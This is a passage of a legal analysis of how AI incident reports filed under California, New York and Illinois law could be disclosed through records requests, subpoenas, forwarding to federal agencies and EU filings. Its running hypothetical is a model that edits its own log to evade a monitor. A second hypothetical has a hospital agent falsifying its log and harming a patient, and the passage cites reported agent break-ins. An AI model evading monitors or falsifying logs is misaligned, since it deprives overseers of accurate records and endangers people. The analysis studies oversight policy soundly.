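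New York's and Illinois's open-records laws have general exemptions of their own, including for trade secrets, law enforcement records and some internal deliberations.

### Voluntary release and suits to block it

None of this stops Cal OES from publishing a report. Exemptions under the Public Records Act let an agency withhold a record but do not require it to. The city of Gilroy, for example, maintained that all its bodycam footage was exempt, but released some of it anyway to avoid a dispute. SB 53's exemption probably works the same way, because it only takes the reports outside the act. The news outlet CalMatters wrote that incident reports "cannot be provided to the public via records requests", which goes slightly too far. Cal OES may refuse such requests, and in ordinary times surely will, but it probably doesn't have to.

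The wording in the other two states supports the same reading. New York's reports are "exempt from disclosure". In Illinois's list of statutory exemptions, the entry for AI reports covers information "exempt from disclosure", while the entry just before it, on digital assets, covers information "prohibited from being disclosed".

Internal-use summaries have firmer protection. All three states require the receiving agency to keep "any reports related to internal use" away from staff who don't need or aren't authorized to see them, which it could hardly do if it published the summaries. The invented incident happened during internal use, so the company could argue that the March notice and the April report are covered too. It could not argue this for an incident involving a customer. The counterargument is that the quoted phrase appears among the rules for internal-use summaries and probably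 refers only to them.

An agency that deliberately gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption for everyone else. Courts may treat an accidental release more leniently. In *Masonite Corp. v. County of Mendocino Air Quality Management Dist.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1996, the trial judge had found that two agencies released some of a manufacturer's data inadvertently, and that this did not turn its trade secrets into public records.

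If Cal OES decided to release the April report, the company could sue to stop it. The California Court of Appeal's *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu USD* (2012) was the first published appellate decision to allow such a suit, known as a reverse-CPRA action after the California Public Records Act. A teacher had tried to stop a school district from giving disciplinary records to a parent. The court held that the teacher could sue but had to show that some law prohibited the release, not just that the records were exempt. The teacher failed to get an injunction.

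So the hypothetical company would not win the case with SB 53's exemption. It would need to rely on the access rule for internal-use reports or on the trade-secret privilege, which has had mixed results in these suits.

Waymo used the privilege successfully. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022), a law firm's account, describes how the DMV first let Waymo redact its application and its answers to follow-up questions. When the requester challenged some of the redactions, the department told Waymo it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. In February 2022 a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction, which kept the material secret while the case continued but did not settle whether it was a trade secret. The requester never tried to join the case, which appears to have been a key factor, according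 to the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022).

The drug company Amgen persuaded a trial judge to stop a state agency from giving Reuters a notice of a price increase, but lost on appeal in 2020. According to Justia's summary of *Amgen Inc. v. Health Care Services*, Amgen could not explain how the notice was still secret after going to more than 170 purchasers who were free to use and share it. The April report is very different because it was filed in confidence with four state offices. But if a state later circulated it among rival developers without restrictions, the company's trade-secret claim would be at risk.

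A company can sue in time only if it knows a release is coming. Waymo and the teacher knew because the agencies told them. An agency also told a former school employee, who sued in September 2024 to keep records from a freelance reporter. The reporter's *McDede Motion to Strike Costs* (2025) describes that case. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to warn a developer before releasing a report.

The person who requested the records can usually join such a suit, but the Marken court noted that a requester who joins can't recover attorney's fees, unlike one who successfully sues an agency for records. Chwe, the parent in that case, argued that these suits undermine the public's right to enforce the act. The Union-Tribune has also fought them, asking the Court of Appeal to reconsider Marken during a dispute over water agencies' records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.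 The trial court in that dispute had awarded the newspaper part of its fees, so the rule on fees may be less strict than the Marken court suggested.

Open-records requests pose little risk to the invented reports. A reporter would get the April report only if Cal OES chose to release it or a judge interpreted the exemption in an unexpected way. A request is more likely to turn up a few revealing sentences in an official's email or confirm that a particular company had filed. The risk of disclosure would be greater in a serious AI emergency, because the first detailed account might go to a local agency that could rely only on the balancing test to withhold it.

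### The case for opening the reports

The objection to this secrecy is that the public cannot tell whether the system works. In Marken, the Court of Appeal quoted the state supreme court's view that access to government files permits checks on "the arbitrary exercise of official power and secrecy in the political process". SB 53 strengthens that argument because Cal OES has no duty to investigate an incident or warn anyone about it. If Cal OES ignored the March notice, the exemption would keep outsiders from learning this through a records request, and the anonymized annual summary would not reveal it.

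CalMatters reported that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state-commissioned report that shaped the law, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it. His group at Stanford University studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to make up for what the state withholds.

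The exemption also has no time limit and no exception for the most serious incidents. If a company lost control of a model and someone died as a result, the victim's family could not use the Public Records Act to make Cal OES hand over the company's report, even ten years later. They would have to try to get it through a lawsuit.

One argument for secrecy, which California's lawmakers gave, is that disclosure could endanger the public or hamper the response. This is persuasive for the April report, which explains how a model can evade a monitor that other companies may also be using. It is much less persuasive for the March notice, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. The argument weakens for both documents once developers have fixed the flaw.

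The other reply is that publication would discourage candor. The April report was voluntary, and a company that expected its transcripts to be published would probably send only the four required items. This argument still applies after a repair, because it depends on whether companies expect publication when they decide what to send. It also applies to some extent to the bare notice. Filing one is compulsory, but the company makes the first judgment about whether an incident was serious enough to report, and publicity would give it another reason to decide that it wasn't.

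The objection is therefore strongest against keeping a bare notice secret long after the incident is over. By then the public-safety reason in SB 53's finding mostly no longer applies, which leaves the argument about candor, and the finding doesn't mention that. California's lawmakers gave such a notice the same permanent exemption as a file of transcripts.

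## Subpoenas, lawsuits and penalties

A litigant with a subpoena is more likely to get an incident report than a reporter with a records request. The California Court of Appeal explained why in *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000). Stuart Marylander, a former hospital executive, was being sued over the purchase of two hospitals. A state agency had guaranteed the loan that paid for them, and Marylander blamed the agency for much of the money lost. His lawyers subpoenaed memos that officials had sent to the governor's office about the buyer's financial problems. The agency refused to hand them over, arguing in part that the Public Records Act exempts the governor's correspondence, and the trial judge agreed.

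The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It reasoned that the Public Records Act opens records to anyone, even a person "with no greater interest than idle curiosity", and that the act's exemptions should be read in that context. A party to a lawsuit has a stronger claim, based on the discovery statutes. Section 7920.200, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, provides that the act does not affect litigants' rights under the state's discovery laws.

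SB 53's exemption therefore gives Cal OES no ground to refuse a subpoena. The California, New York and Illinois laws also contain no rule on discovery or on whether a court may admit a report as evidence. All three preserve "rights or remedies under existing law", a clause that a plaintiff would surely cite.

California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's reporting rules, gives stronger protection to the records of a program for nurses. It makes them confidential and "not subject to discovery or subpoena", according to the text on FindLaw. A judge comparing the two rules would probably conclude that the legislature chose not to give AI reports the same protection.

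### California's official-information privilege

Cal OES would still have something to argue. Section 1040 of the state's evidence code, as FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* sets it out, gives public bodies a privilege for "official information", meaning information that a public employee acquired in confidence on the job and that the government has not already made public. Both the March notice and the April report fit that description. The privilege has two branches:

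- If a federal or California statute forbids disclosure, the agency can refuse outright.
- Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice". The agency wins only if confidentiality weighs more.

Cal OES could try to use the first branch by citing SB 53's rule that only staff with a specific need to know may see reports related to internal use. But that rule covers access within the agency and doesn't mention courts. California courts have also been reluctant to treat general confidentiality rules as absolute protection. Midpage, a legal research service, lists decisions from 2002 and 2010 holding that a statute can make agency records confidential without creating an absolute privilege in litigation.

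The second branch is therefore more likely, and the outcome would depend on what the plaintiff asked for. In the California Court of Appeal's *Bd. of Registered Nursing v. Superior Court of Orange Cnty* (2021), drug companies facing a lawsuit over opioid marketing subpoenaed four state agencies. One request covered essentially every document about drug use and abuse in California over 30 years. The trial judge ordered the agencies to hand over complete investigation files and hundreds of millions of prescription records. The Court of Appeal threw out those orders because the requests were far too broad and disclosing the complete files would intrude on privacy and the official-information privilege.

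A demand for "the amended report that the company filed in April 2027" would not have that problem. It would be more like Marylander's subpoena, which identified each memo by date and author. The judge would then have to weigh that particular document. Section 915 of the evidence code, which Justia reproduces, allows the judge to read it in private if there is no other way to decide.

Cal OES would struggle to name any harm from disclosing the March notice. It would have two decent arguments for withholding the April report. Other developers may have the same weakness, and companies may stop volunteering detail if the state hands it to plaintiffs. Cal OES could add that the plaintiff doesn't need the state's copy, because the company has the same transcripts. A judge might well accept that and tell the plaintiff to seek the transcripts from the company, which might then have to produce them.

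The privilege also has gaps for the company. It belongs to the agency, so the company can't insist that Cal OES claim it, and an authorized official can waive it by consenting to disclosure. The company might also not hear about the subpoena in time. In the opioid case, the court required the drug companies to notify the doctors and nurses whose identities the files would reveal. But the notice rule the court applied protects consumers' personal records and doesn't cover corporations, and SB 53 has no notice rule of its own.

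A filing deadline may help Cal OES more than privilege does. After an agency objects to a subpoena for documents, the litigant has 60 days to ask a judge to enforce it. According to the California court's opinion, the drug companies negotiated with two medical licensing agencies for months and filed six months too late, although the agencies had produced some documents during that time.

It is less clear whether officials' own notes are protected. The Court of Appeal also relied on a "deliberative process" privilege, which protects the internal discussions behind government decisions. A civil-procedure blog's commentary, *Bd. of Registered Nursing v. Superior Court* (2021), objects that privileges in California must come from a statute and that no statute creates this one. The email in which a Cal OES engineer asks whether the model could edit its log might therefore have to pass the same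 balancing test as the report. The email would have even less protection in Illinois, where the state supreme court refused to adopt a deliberative process privilege in *People ex rel. Birkett v. City of Chicago* (1998).

### Trade secrets, protective orders and sealing

The company owns the trade-secret privilege and can claim it whatever Cal OES does. In a lawsuit, the usual result is a compromise. Since *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court*, a 1992 case about tire formulas, California courts have required the party seeking a secret to show that it needs the information to prove a specific part of its case. If it shows this, the owner must explain why a protective order would not be enough.

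A protective order limits who may read documents exchanged in discovery and how they may use them. For the April transcripts, a judge might allow access only to the plaintiff's outside lawyers and one or two technical experts, on computers without an internet connection, and require them to destroy their copies after the case. Such an order would protect reasonably well against an attacker or rival learning how to evade the monitor, but it wouldn't reduce the company's risk of losing the case, which worries its lawyers most.

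The protection also weakens as the case proceeds. Once a party attaches a transcript to a motion that could decide the case, or shows it to a jury, the public has a presumptive right to see it. To seal it, a California judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that disclosure would probably harm that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would work. An unfixed security flaw could meet that test, but by the time of a trial, two or three years after the report, the company should have fixed the flaw and would have trouble arguing that it was still dangerous.

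### New York's shield for bank records

New York has put its AI office inside a department whose bank examination files already have strong legal protection. Section 36(10) of the state's Banking Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination*, makes reports of bank examinations and investigations, along with related correspondence and memoranda, "confidential communications" that "shall not be subject to subpoena". Nobody may publish them unless the superintendent who heads the department decides that publication would serve justice and the public, or another law specifically authorizes it. The protection extends to authenticated copies in the bank's own files and to material the department has shared with other regulators.

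Courts read this provision broadly. After the department settled with Deutsche Bank in July 2020, partly over the bank's dealings with Danske Bank's Estonian branch, Jonathan Davenport requested everything that third parties had given the department in connection with the settlement. The department released nothing. In *Davenport v New York State Dept. of Fin. Servs* (2023), a trial judge in the Supreme Court, New York County, upheld the refusal, ruling that the court could not compel even a redacted release.

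Davenport lost again on appeal in *Matter of Davenport v New York State Dept. of Fin. Servs* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2024). The Department of Financial Services had interpreted "correspondence" to include documents that a bank attaches to its letters and emails, and the court deferred to that reading as rational. It also held that the agency didn't have to list what it was withholding. The trial judge had quoted the subpoena bar, but the case didn't test it because Davenport had made a records request, not served a subpoena.

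If this rule applied to the April report, the attached transcripts would count as correspondence, and a plaintiff's subpoena to the department would fail. The RAISE Act contains no similar rule.

DIGIT would have a weak argument that the banking rule covers incident reports. In its favor, Section 36(10) begins with "all reports of examinations and investigations" and mentions copies held by "the department", which now includes DIGIT, and Davenport shows that courts will defer to the department's reading of this provision. But the section concerns examinations and investigations under the Banking Law, while the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and filing with a bank regulator doesn't make an AI developer a bank. A notice that a company sends on its own initiative is also not obviously correspondence about an investigation. When New York's lawmakers want to give other businesses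 this protection, they write it into the law. For example, another statute published by the New York State Senate uses the same subpoena wording for a different group of the department's licensees.

DIGIT probably can't fill the gap by writing a rule, because its rulemaking power covers carrying out the RAISE Act, and an agency can't ordinarily exempt itself from a court's subpoena that way. That leaves the common-law privilege that New York courts recognize for confidential communications to public officials, which also depends on weighing the public interest. Reports from an AI developer and a bank to the same department could therefore have very different protection.

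### Why a federal court may ignore state privileges

Even the banking rule does not bind federal courts in every case, and no state legislature can change that. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal court applies state privilege law in a civil case only where state law governs the claim or defense. If a patient from Nevada sues a California developer for negligence in federal court, California's privileges apply. Federal privilege law applies if shareholders sue under federal securities law, or if a company sues under the federal computer-crime statute because a model broke into its servers.

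Federal judges recognize a qualified privilege for official information under federal law. They often give weight to a state's reasons for secrecy, but they decide for themselves whether a document must be disclosed. When a lawsuit combines federal and state claims and the same document bears on both, they generally apply federal privilege law. A plaintiff with a plausible federal claim can therefore avoid a state privilege by adding that claim to the case.

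### The invented report in a private lawsuit

Nobody was hurt in the hypothetical incident of March 2027, so there was no obvious plaintiff. Suppose that in 2028 another of the company's AI agents, working in a hospital, edits its log in the same way to hide its actions. It disrupts the hospital's scheduling system, and a patient who misses urgent treatment as a result sues the company for negligence.

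New York and Illinois rule out private suits for violations of their reporting laws. California's law doesn't expressly do so. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, but a plaintiff who had lost money might try to use a violation to bring a claim under the state's unfair competition law. These rules matter little to the patient, whose claim rests on ordinary negligence. The patient's lawyer needs proof that the company knew its monitors could fail this way and did too little about it, and the April report supplies that proof in a single document.

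The lawyer would first ask the company for the report. Open-records exemptions wouldn't apply because the company isn't a public agency, and neither would section 1040, which protects information held by government. The lawyer could also demand the original transcripts, the servers' connection records, the engineers' messages and the internal postmortem, and could question the engineers under oath. All of this would be available even if the company had never told the state anything.

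The state's copy may add little to the company's risk of having to produce the transcripts in a lawsuit. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that reaches discovery, and an 80 percent chance that the plaintiff would then find the transcripts in the company's own files. Even if the company files nothing with the state, it faces an 8 percent risk of having to produce them. If filing made their discovery certain in any such lawsuit, the risk would rise to 10 percent. These figures are made up, and filing could also make a lawsuit more likely, but most of the exposure comes from the incident and the records it left.

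Filing does add some risks of its own, and they come mainly from what the company writes for the state:

- **An admission.** Engineers would rarely describe the incident in their own messages as bluntly as the March notice has to. The rule against hearsay wouldn't keep the notice out, because a party's own statement is usually admissible against it.
- **A date.** The notice fixes the latest day on which the company can plausibly claim to have been unaware of the problem.
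- **A guide to the evidence.** The April report tells a lawyer which logs matter and what went wrong, which could save months of searching.
- **Loss of attorney-client privilege.** In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company had given federal authorities its lawyers' report on an internal investigation, under a confidentiality agreement. The California Court of Appeal held that this gave up the privilege, so other litigants could have the report too.

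The risk of losing privilege is greatest for the April report, which is the more useful filing. In California, a company gives up the privilege only by disclosing without coercion. The March notice is compulsory, so the company has a good argument that filing it gives up nothing. The April report is voluntary, so a careful lawyer would remove anything that came from the legal team's own investigation, which may well include the best analysis of the cause.

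### Penalties and the attorneys general

The state is a more awkward adversary, because it may already have the report and no use restriction limits what it does with the document. Only an attorney general can seek the penalties for failing to report, for making false statements about risk, or for departing from a published safety framework, and all three laws give that official a way to get the incident report:

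| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the Attorney General gets the report | Cal OES may forward it | DIGIT must consider forwarding it, as appropriate | The developer files it there directly |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Penalty for false registration details | No registration | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
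| Private suits for breaking the reporting law | Not expressly ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Limits on using a report as evidence | None | None | None |

An incident is not itself a violation, but the report of it could prove that the company committed one. Suppose the company promised in its published framework that models could not alter the records used to monitor them. The April report would show that this promise was false at least until March 2027, and an attorney general could seek a penalty for failing to follow the framework. The internal-use summaries could make the company's position worse if it had recently described the monitor as reliable in one of them.

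Filing therefore adds more risk in a penalty case than in a private lawsuit. The patient already knows about the injury and can demand the company's own records. An attorney general can demand them too, but might never know to look if the incident stayed inside the company and no employee reported it.

A privilege against discovery might not solve this problem. In *Arnett v. Dal Cielo* (1996), the California Supreme Court considered a law that shields hospitals' peer-review records from discovery. It held that the state medical board could still demand those records while investigating a doctor, because "discovery" meant the exchange of evidence between parties to a lawsuit. Lawmakers would need a separate provision to protect reports from the state's own enforcers.

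A penalty case against one developer could also expose another developer's reports. In the opioid litigation, defendant companies subpoenaed state agencies for evidence that doctors and pharmacists had caused the harm. A developer accused of careless monitoring might subpoena its rivals' reports from Cal OES to show that the whole industry made the same mistake. A protective order would be essential because a competitor would be requesting the reports.

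A serious lawsuit could cost a large developer far more than the penalties for not reporting an incident. A developer that reported to none of the three states would face at most $3 million in total penalties for first violations, or $7 million if it had violated all three laws before. If it thought there was a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a first offense would be $300,000. A company that compared only these sums would have reason to decide that a borderline incident didn't qualify. But if the concealment came to light, it would badly damage the company's standing with juries, customers and legislators.

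False statements carry the same penalties. The ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, including statements made to the state in confidence. It does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that files within 72 hours and turns out to be wrong should not be penalized. The ban still gives companies a reason to keep their reports short, because an investigator has many more claims to check in a long technical account than in two general sentences, which contain little that could be false.

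### A legislative subpoena

The Assembly committee that questioned Cal OES in August might want to see how the agency handled the invented incident. The committee could start with a request, because SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the Legislature after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

If Cal OES refused, the committee could issue a subpoena. California's evidence code applies its privileges to legislative inquiries as well as trials, so the agency could again claim that the need for confidentiality outweighed the need for disclosure. That claim would be harder to sustain against lawmakers than against a private plaintiff, because lawmakers wrote the reporting law and oversee and fund the agency, and because only the agency's files could show whether anyone read the March notice properly.

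The bigger risk for the company comes after the Legislature has the report. SB 53 doesn't require the Legislature to keep it secret, and a committee has no equivalent of the judge who enforces a protective order. Members could agree to read the April report in a closed room, or one of them could quote from it at a televised hearing. Congress would be even harder to resist, because its committees have long maintained that common-law privileges don't bind them.

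### Does the exposure make reports thinner?

The argument for protecting incident reports is that companies will otherwise let their lawyers write them. Lawyers already expect something similar in New York, where the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person, entity or factor caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), in the New York Law Journal, described the governor's changes as letting companies qualify their liability "by hedging" about what they controlled and what a third party controlled. The clause concerns defenses to a claim, but a company that plans to blame a software supplier in court will avoid writing anything in its incident report that contradicts that defense.

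Fear of lawsuits, like fear of publicity, matters most for the voluntary April report. The company gets no legal benefit from sending it, so its lawyers could reasonably advise against attaching the transcripts even if its engineers wanted other developers to learn from them.

How often this would happen is unknown. Some of the lawyers' caution would remain even if the law changed, because a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what its engineers write down whether or not it files a report. Other industries have tried stronger protection. Congress has barred the use of certain cyber incident reports as evidence, while courts have disagreed about whether airlines can withhold voluntary safety reports from crash victims' families.

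One argument for letting people use the reports is that a patient injured by a failure the company had already described to four state offices has a strong claim to see that description. California's lawmakers listed accountability among the benefits of transparency, and wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Lawsuits are one of the main ways to enforce due care, and they matter more where the receiving agency has no duty to investigate. A complete ban on using reports as evidence would also make the penalty for false reports unenforceable, because an attorney general can't prove that a report was false without showing it to a judge.

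A narrower rule would avoid most of these objections. It could keep the voluntary report out of private lawsuits and framework penalties, leave the original logs and messages open to discovery, and make an exception for cases about whether the report itself was false. The patient would usually lose little, because they could still obtain the company's own records. The company's lawyers would no longer have their best reasons for holding back the April report.

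But the exceptions may include the incidents that matter most. In the invented case, the model falsified its log, so the company's later reconstruction may be the only accurate account of what happened. If the company had not kept the servers' connection records, a rule that protected the April report would leave the patient with only the falsified log. Such a rule would need to come with a duty to preserve the underlying evidence, which none of the three reporting laws now imposes.

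## Copies held by other governments

By the end of March 2027, the invented company has filed the same notice with four offices in three states. Each office may pass it on. The federal government now wants to hear about such incidents directly, and the European Union imposes its own reporting duty. Someone who can't get the April report from Cal OES can therefore ask another government for it under a different law.

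### Forwarding by the states

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same list. Neither list mentions foreign governments, and "state agencies" most naturally means that state's own agencies.

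New York's law is looser. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include a federal laboratory, another state's attorney general or a foreign regulator. DIGIT can also send internal-use summaries, which the forwarding clauses in California and Illinois don't mention.

Officials in California and Illinois "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they send a report. In New York, DIGIT "may consider" the same risks. The other factors the state's law lists, such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies, mostly favor sending the report.

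The difference may matter little in practice, because "strongly consider" doesn't require a written finding, notice to the company or a promise of secrecy from the recipient. An official who briefly considered the risks and then sent the transcripts to the federal government would probably have complied.

Under an older rule in the California Public Records Act, an agency that shares an exempt record with another government agency doesn't waive the exemption if the recipient agrees to keep the record confidential. A careful official would still get that agreement, but it protects only the California agency's copy. The recipient still has to answer requests under its own open-records law.

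New York's lawmakers tried to protect forwarded copies by making them exempt "under article six of the public officers law". Article six is the state's Freedom of Information Law, which binds only state and local agencies in New York. The clause would protect a copy DIGIT sent to the New York Attorney General, but not one it sent to a federal agency or another state.

An attorney general in a state with no AI law would have to release the April report unless a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, covered it. Even California's exemption might not cover a copy that its Attorney General received from New York, because the exemption applies to reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services".

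### Exemption 4 and the federal copy

If Cal OES forwards the April report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to that copy. FOIA lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects, but only if Congress passed that statute, so SB 53's exemption doesn't qualify.

The company would rely mainly on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". For 45 years, federal courts generally held that information a company had to submit was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

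The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. The department lost at trial and decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association appealed instead. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

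The April report has a good chance of meeting that test. The company keeps its transcripts and the design of its monitor private, and it uses both in building its product. The assurance is less certain, because the promise of confidentiality came from California, not the federal government. The company would be safer if the federal agency gave its own assurance.

The March notice might not qualify as "commercial" information. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington considered a request for the names of companies that had supplied drugs for executions. It held that information does not become commercial just because disclosing it would have commercial consequences. A notice containing little more than "our model deceived us" could affect a company's share price without including any business information.

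The company could respond by citing a 1992 decision in which the same appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold reports on safety problems at nuclear power plants. An industry group had given the agency those reports voluntarily, on condition that it not release them, and the court treated them as commercial. They resemble the April report more than the March notice, because they were voluntary and explained what had gone wrong.

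A company's habit of publishing detailed accounts of its incidents could count against it, because a requester can argue that the company does not customarily keep this kind of information private. Publishing one account wouldn't expose every unpublished detail, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish less.

In other ways, a federal copy is better protected from disclosure than Cal OES's copy. Cal OES can probably publish an exempt report if it chooses to, while a federal employee who releases confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. A state court also generally can't enforce a subpoena against a federal agency. The injured patient's lawyer would have to request the report under the agency's own rules and, if it refused, challenge the refusal in federal court.

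A 1987 executive order usually requires federal agencies to notify whoever submitted confidential business information before releasing it. The order counts state governments as submitters, so if Cal OES forwarded the report, the notice might go to Cal OES, which has no duty to tell the company.

### The federal reporting channel

Since October 2026, the federal government has been asking developers directly for incident reports. The requests began after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The force's statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

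The force held its first formal meeting on October 15. It adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). According to Hoefer, it also put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. The force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began with that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027, about two weeks before the invented incident.

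On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. The ninth is "Notify Government". Hoefer describes channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the definition has no threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The invented incident and the Hugging Face break-in both easily qualify. Federal agencies may therefore collect files on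 many incidents that no state has a right to be told about.

By mid-November the administration had turned from threats to incentives. At a closed White House meeting on November 12, task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The officials thought older standards for acting on cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information.

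This recommendation would work as a weak, informal use restriction. It is addressed to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and agencies could abandon it after a company had filed. The Federal Trade Commission had raised the prospect of legal action over AI product safety only weeks earlier. On November 30, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

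A federal copy's protection depends on which office has it. The NSA has a statute allowing it to withhold information about its activities, and FOIA recognizes that statute. NIST has no comparable protection covering all its activities and would probably have to rely on FOIA's Exemption 4. CISA also receives reports under federal cyber incident laws, which have their own protections.

FOIA may not cover a copy held only by the White House task force. In 1993 the appeals court in Washington held that a task force of senior officials who advised the president on deregulation was not an "agency" under the act. But FOIA would cover a copy in Michael's office at the Pentagon.

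Reports may also move between these offices informally. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says officials at NIST's AI center were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A company that sends transcripts to NIST for technical advice can't assume only engineers will read them.

### When a federal report replaces the state one

A developer can report under a federal standard instead of a state's own rules if the state has designated that standard as equivalent. It must first declare its intention to the state. The three laws differ on the details:

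| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a qualifying federal standard | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Federal standard must require independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| What the federal standard can replace | The incident reporting section | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Copy of the federal report for the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

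California could therefore receive no incident reports from developers if Cal OES designated a federal standard and all six large developers chose to follow it. The agency would still get their internal-use summaries and any reports from the public, but its annual summary could be nearly empty even in a year with several serious incidents.

Breaking the designated federal standard would still violate SB 53, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty, but would first have to find out about the violation. The best evidence would be in a federal file that California had no right to see. Cal OES could prevent this by designating only a standard under which the state gets a copy, or by not designating one.

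Illinois could lose more because a federal standard can replace its whole act, so a developer might be able to stop sending internal-use summaries too. The audit condition makes this unlikely for now. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump endorses outside auditors, but it is nonbinding.

The October practices cover too little to replace the state laws, even though those laws accept federal "guidance documents" as well as binding rules for designation. The practices' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an operator or attacker told the agent to take. The states would require a report if hackers stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, or if a model helped a terrorist who asked for a weapon design and the weapon caused mass deaths. Neither event would necessarily be a control incident under the October practices.

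Designating voluntary guidance would also weaken New York's right to copies. Developers there must send DIGIT copies of reports "required by such federal standards", and a company could argue that voluntary guidance doesn't require any reports.

### The European Union's copy

OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future incidents.

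Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A single incident could therefore create files at several national authorities as well as at the AI Office in Brussels. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields.

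European reports can contain much more than the American notices, so a company that tells California as little as possible may still have to give the EU a full account. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, calls for reports to cover the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause. The EU would expect most of what the invented company volunteers in its April report.

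The Commission also seems to read the reports it receives. OpenAI filed one about agents that had taken over a German wiki, an incident outside researchers discovered. A Commission spokesperson emphasized precise remedial measures, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* infers from this that officials are examining the report's substance.

The invented incident might not be reportable in Europe, because the company was using the model internally and had not released it. According to The Next Web, Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. The act also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when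 a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

Article 78 of the act sets a general confidentiality rule, which Article 55 applies to incident reports. The Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, security interests, and the integrity of investigations. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. None of the three American state laws requires such an arrangement before an agency forwards a report.

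Article 78 still allows official warnings, and the EU's general law on access to documents allows an overriding public interest to outweigh a company's commercial interests. Article 78 also doesn't protect the company's own copy of the report. The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an American plaintiff could still demand the European report from the company and compare it with the notice filed in California. Any contradiction between the two would be useful at trial and might help an attorney general prove that one was false.

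### Expertise against the weakest protection

The reason to share reports is that the agencies receiving them often lack the expertise to use them. NIST's AI center tests models, and the NSA knows how intruders conceal their activity. If Cal OES forwarded the April report, federal experts could check whether other companies' models also edit their logs. Arnold and Llerena concluded from the Hugging Face case that governments need better information-sharing requirements.

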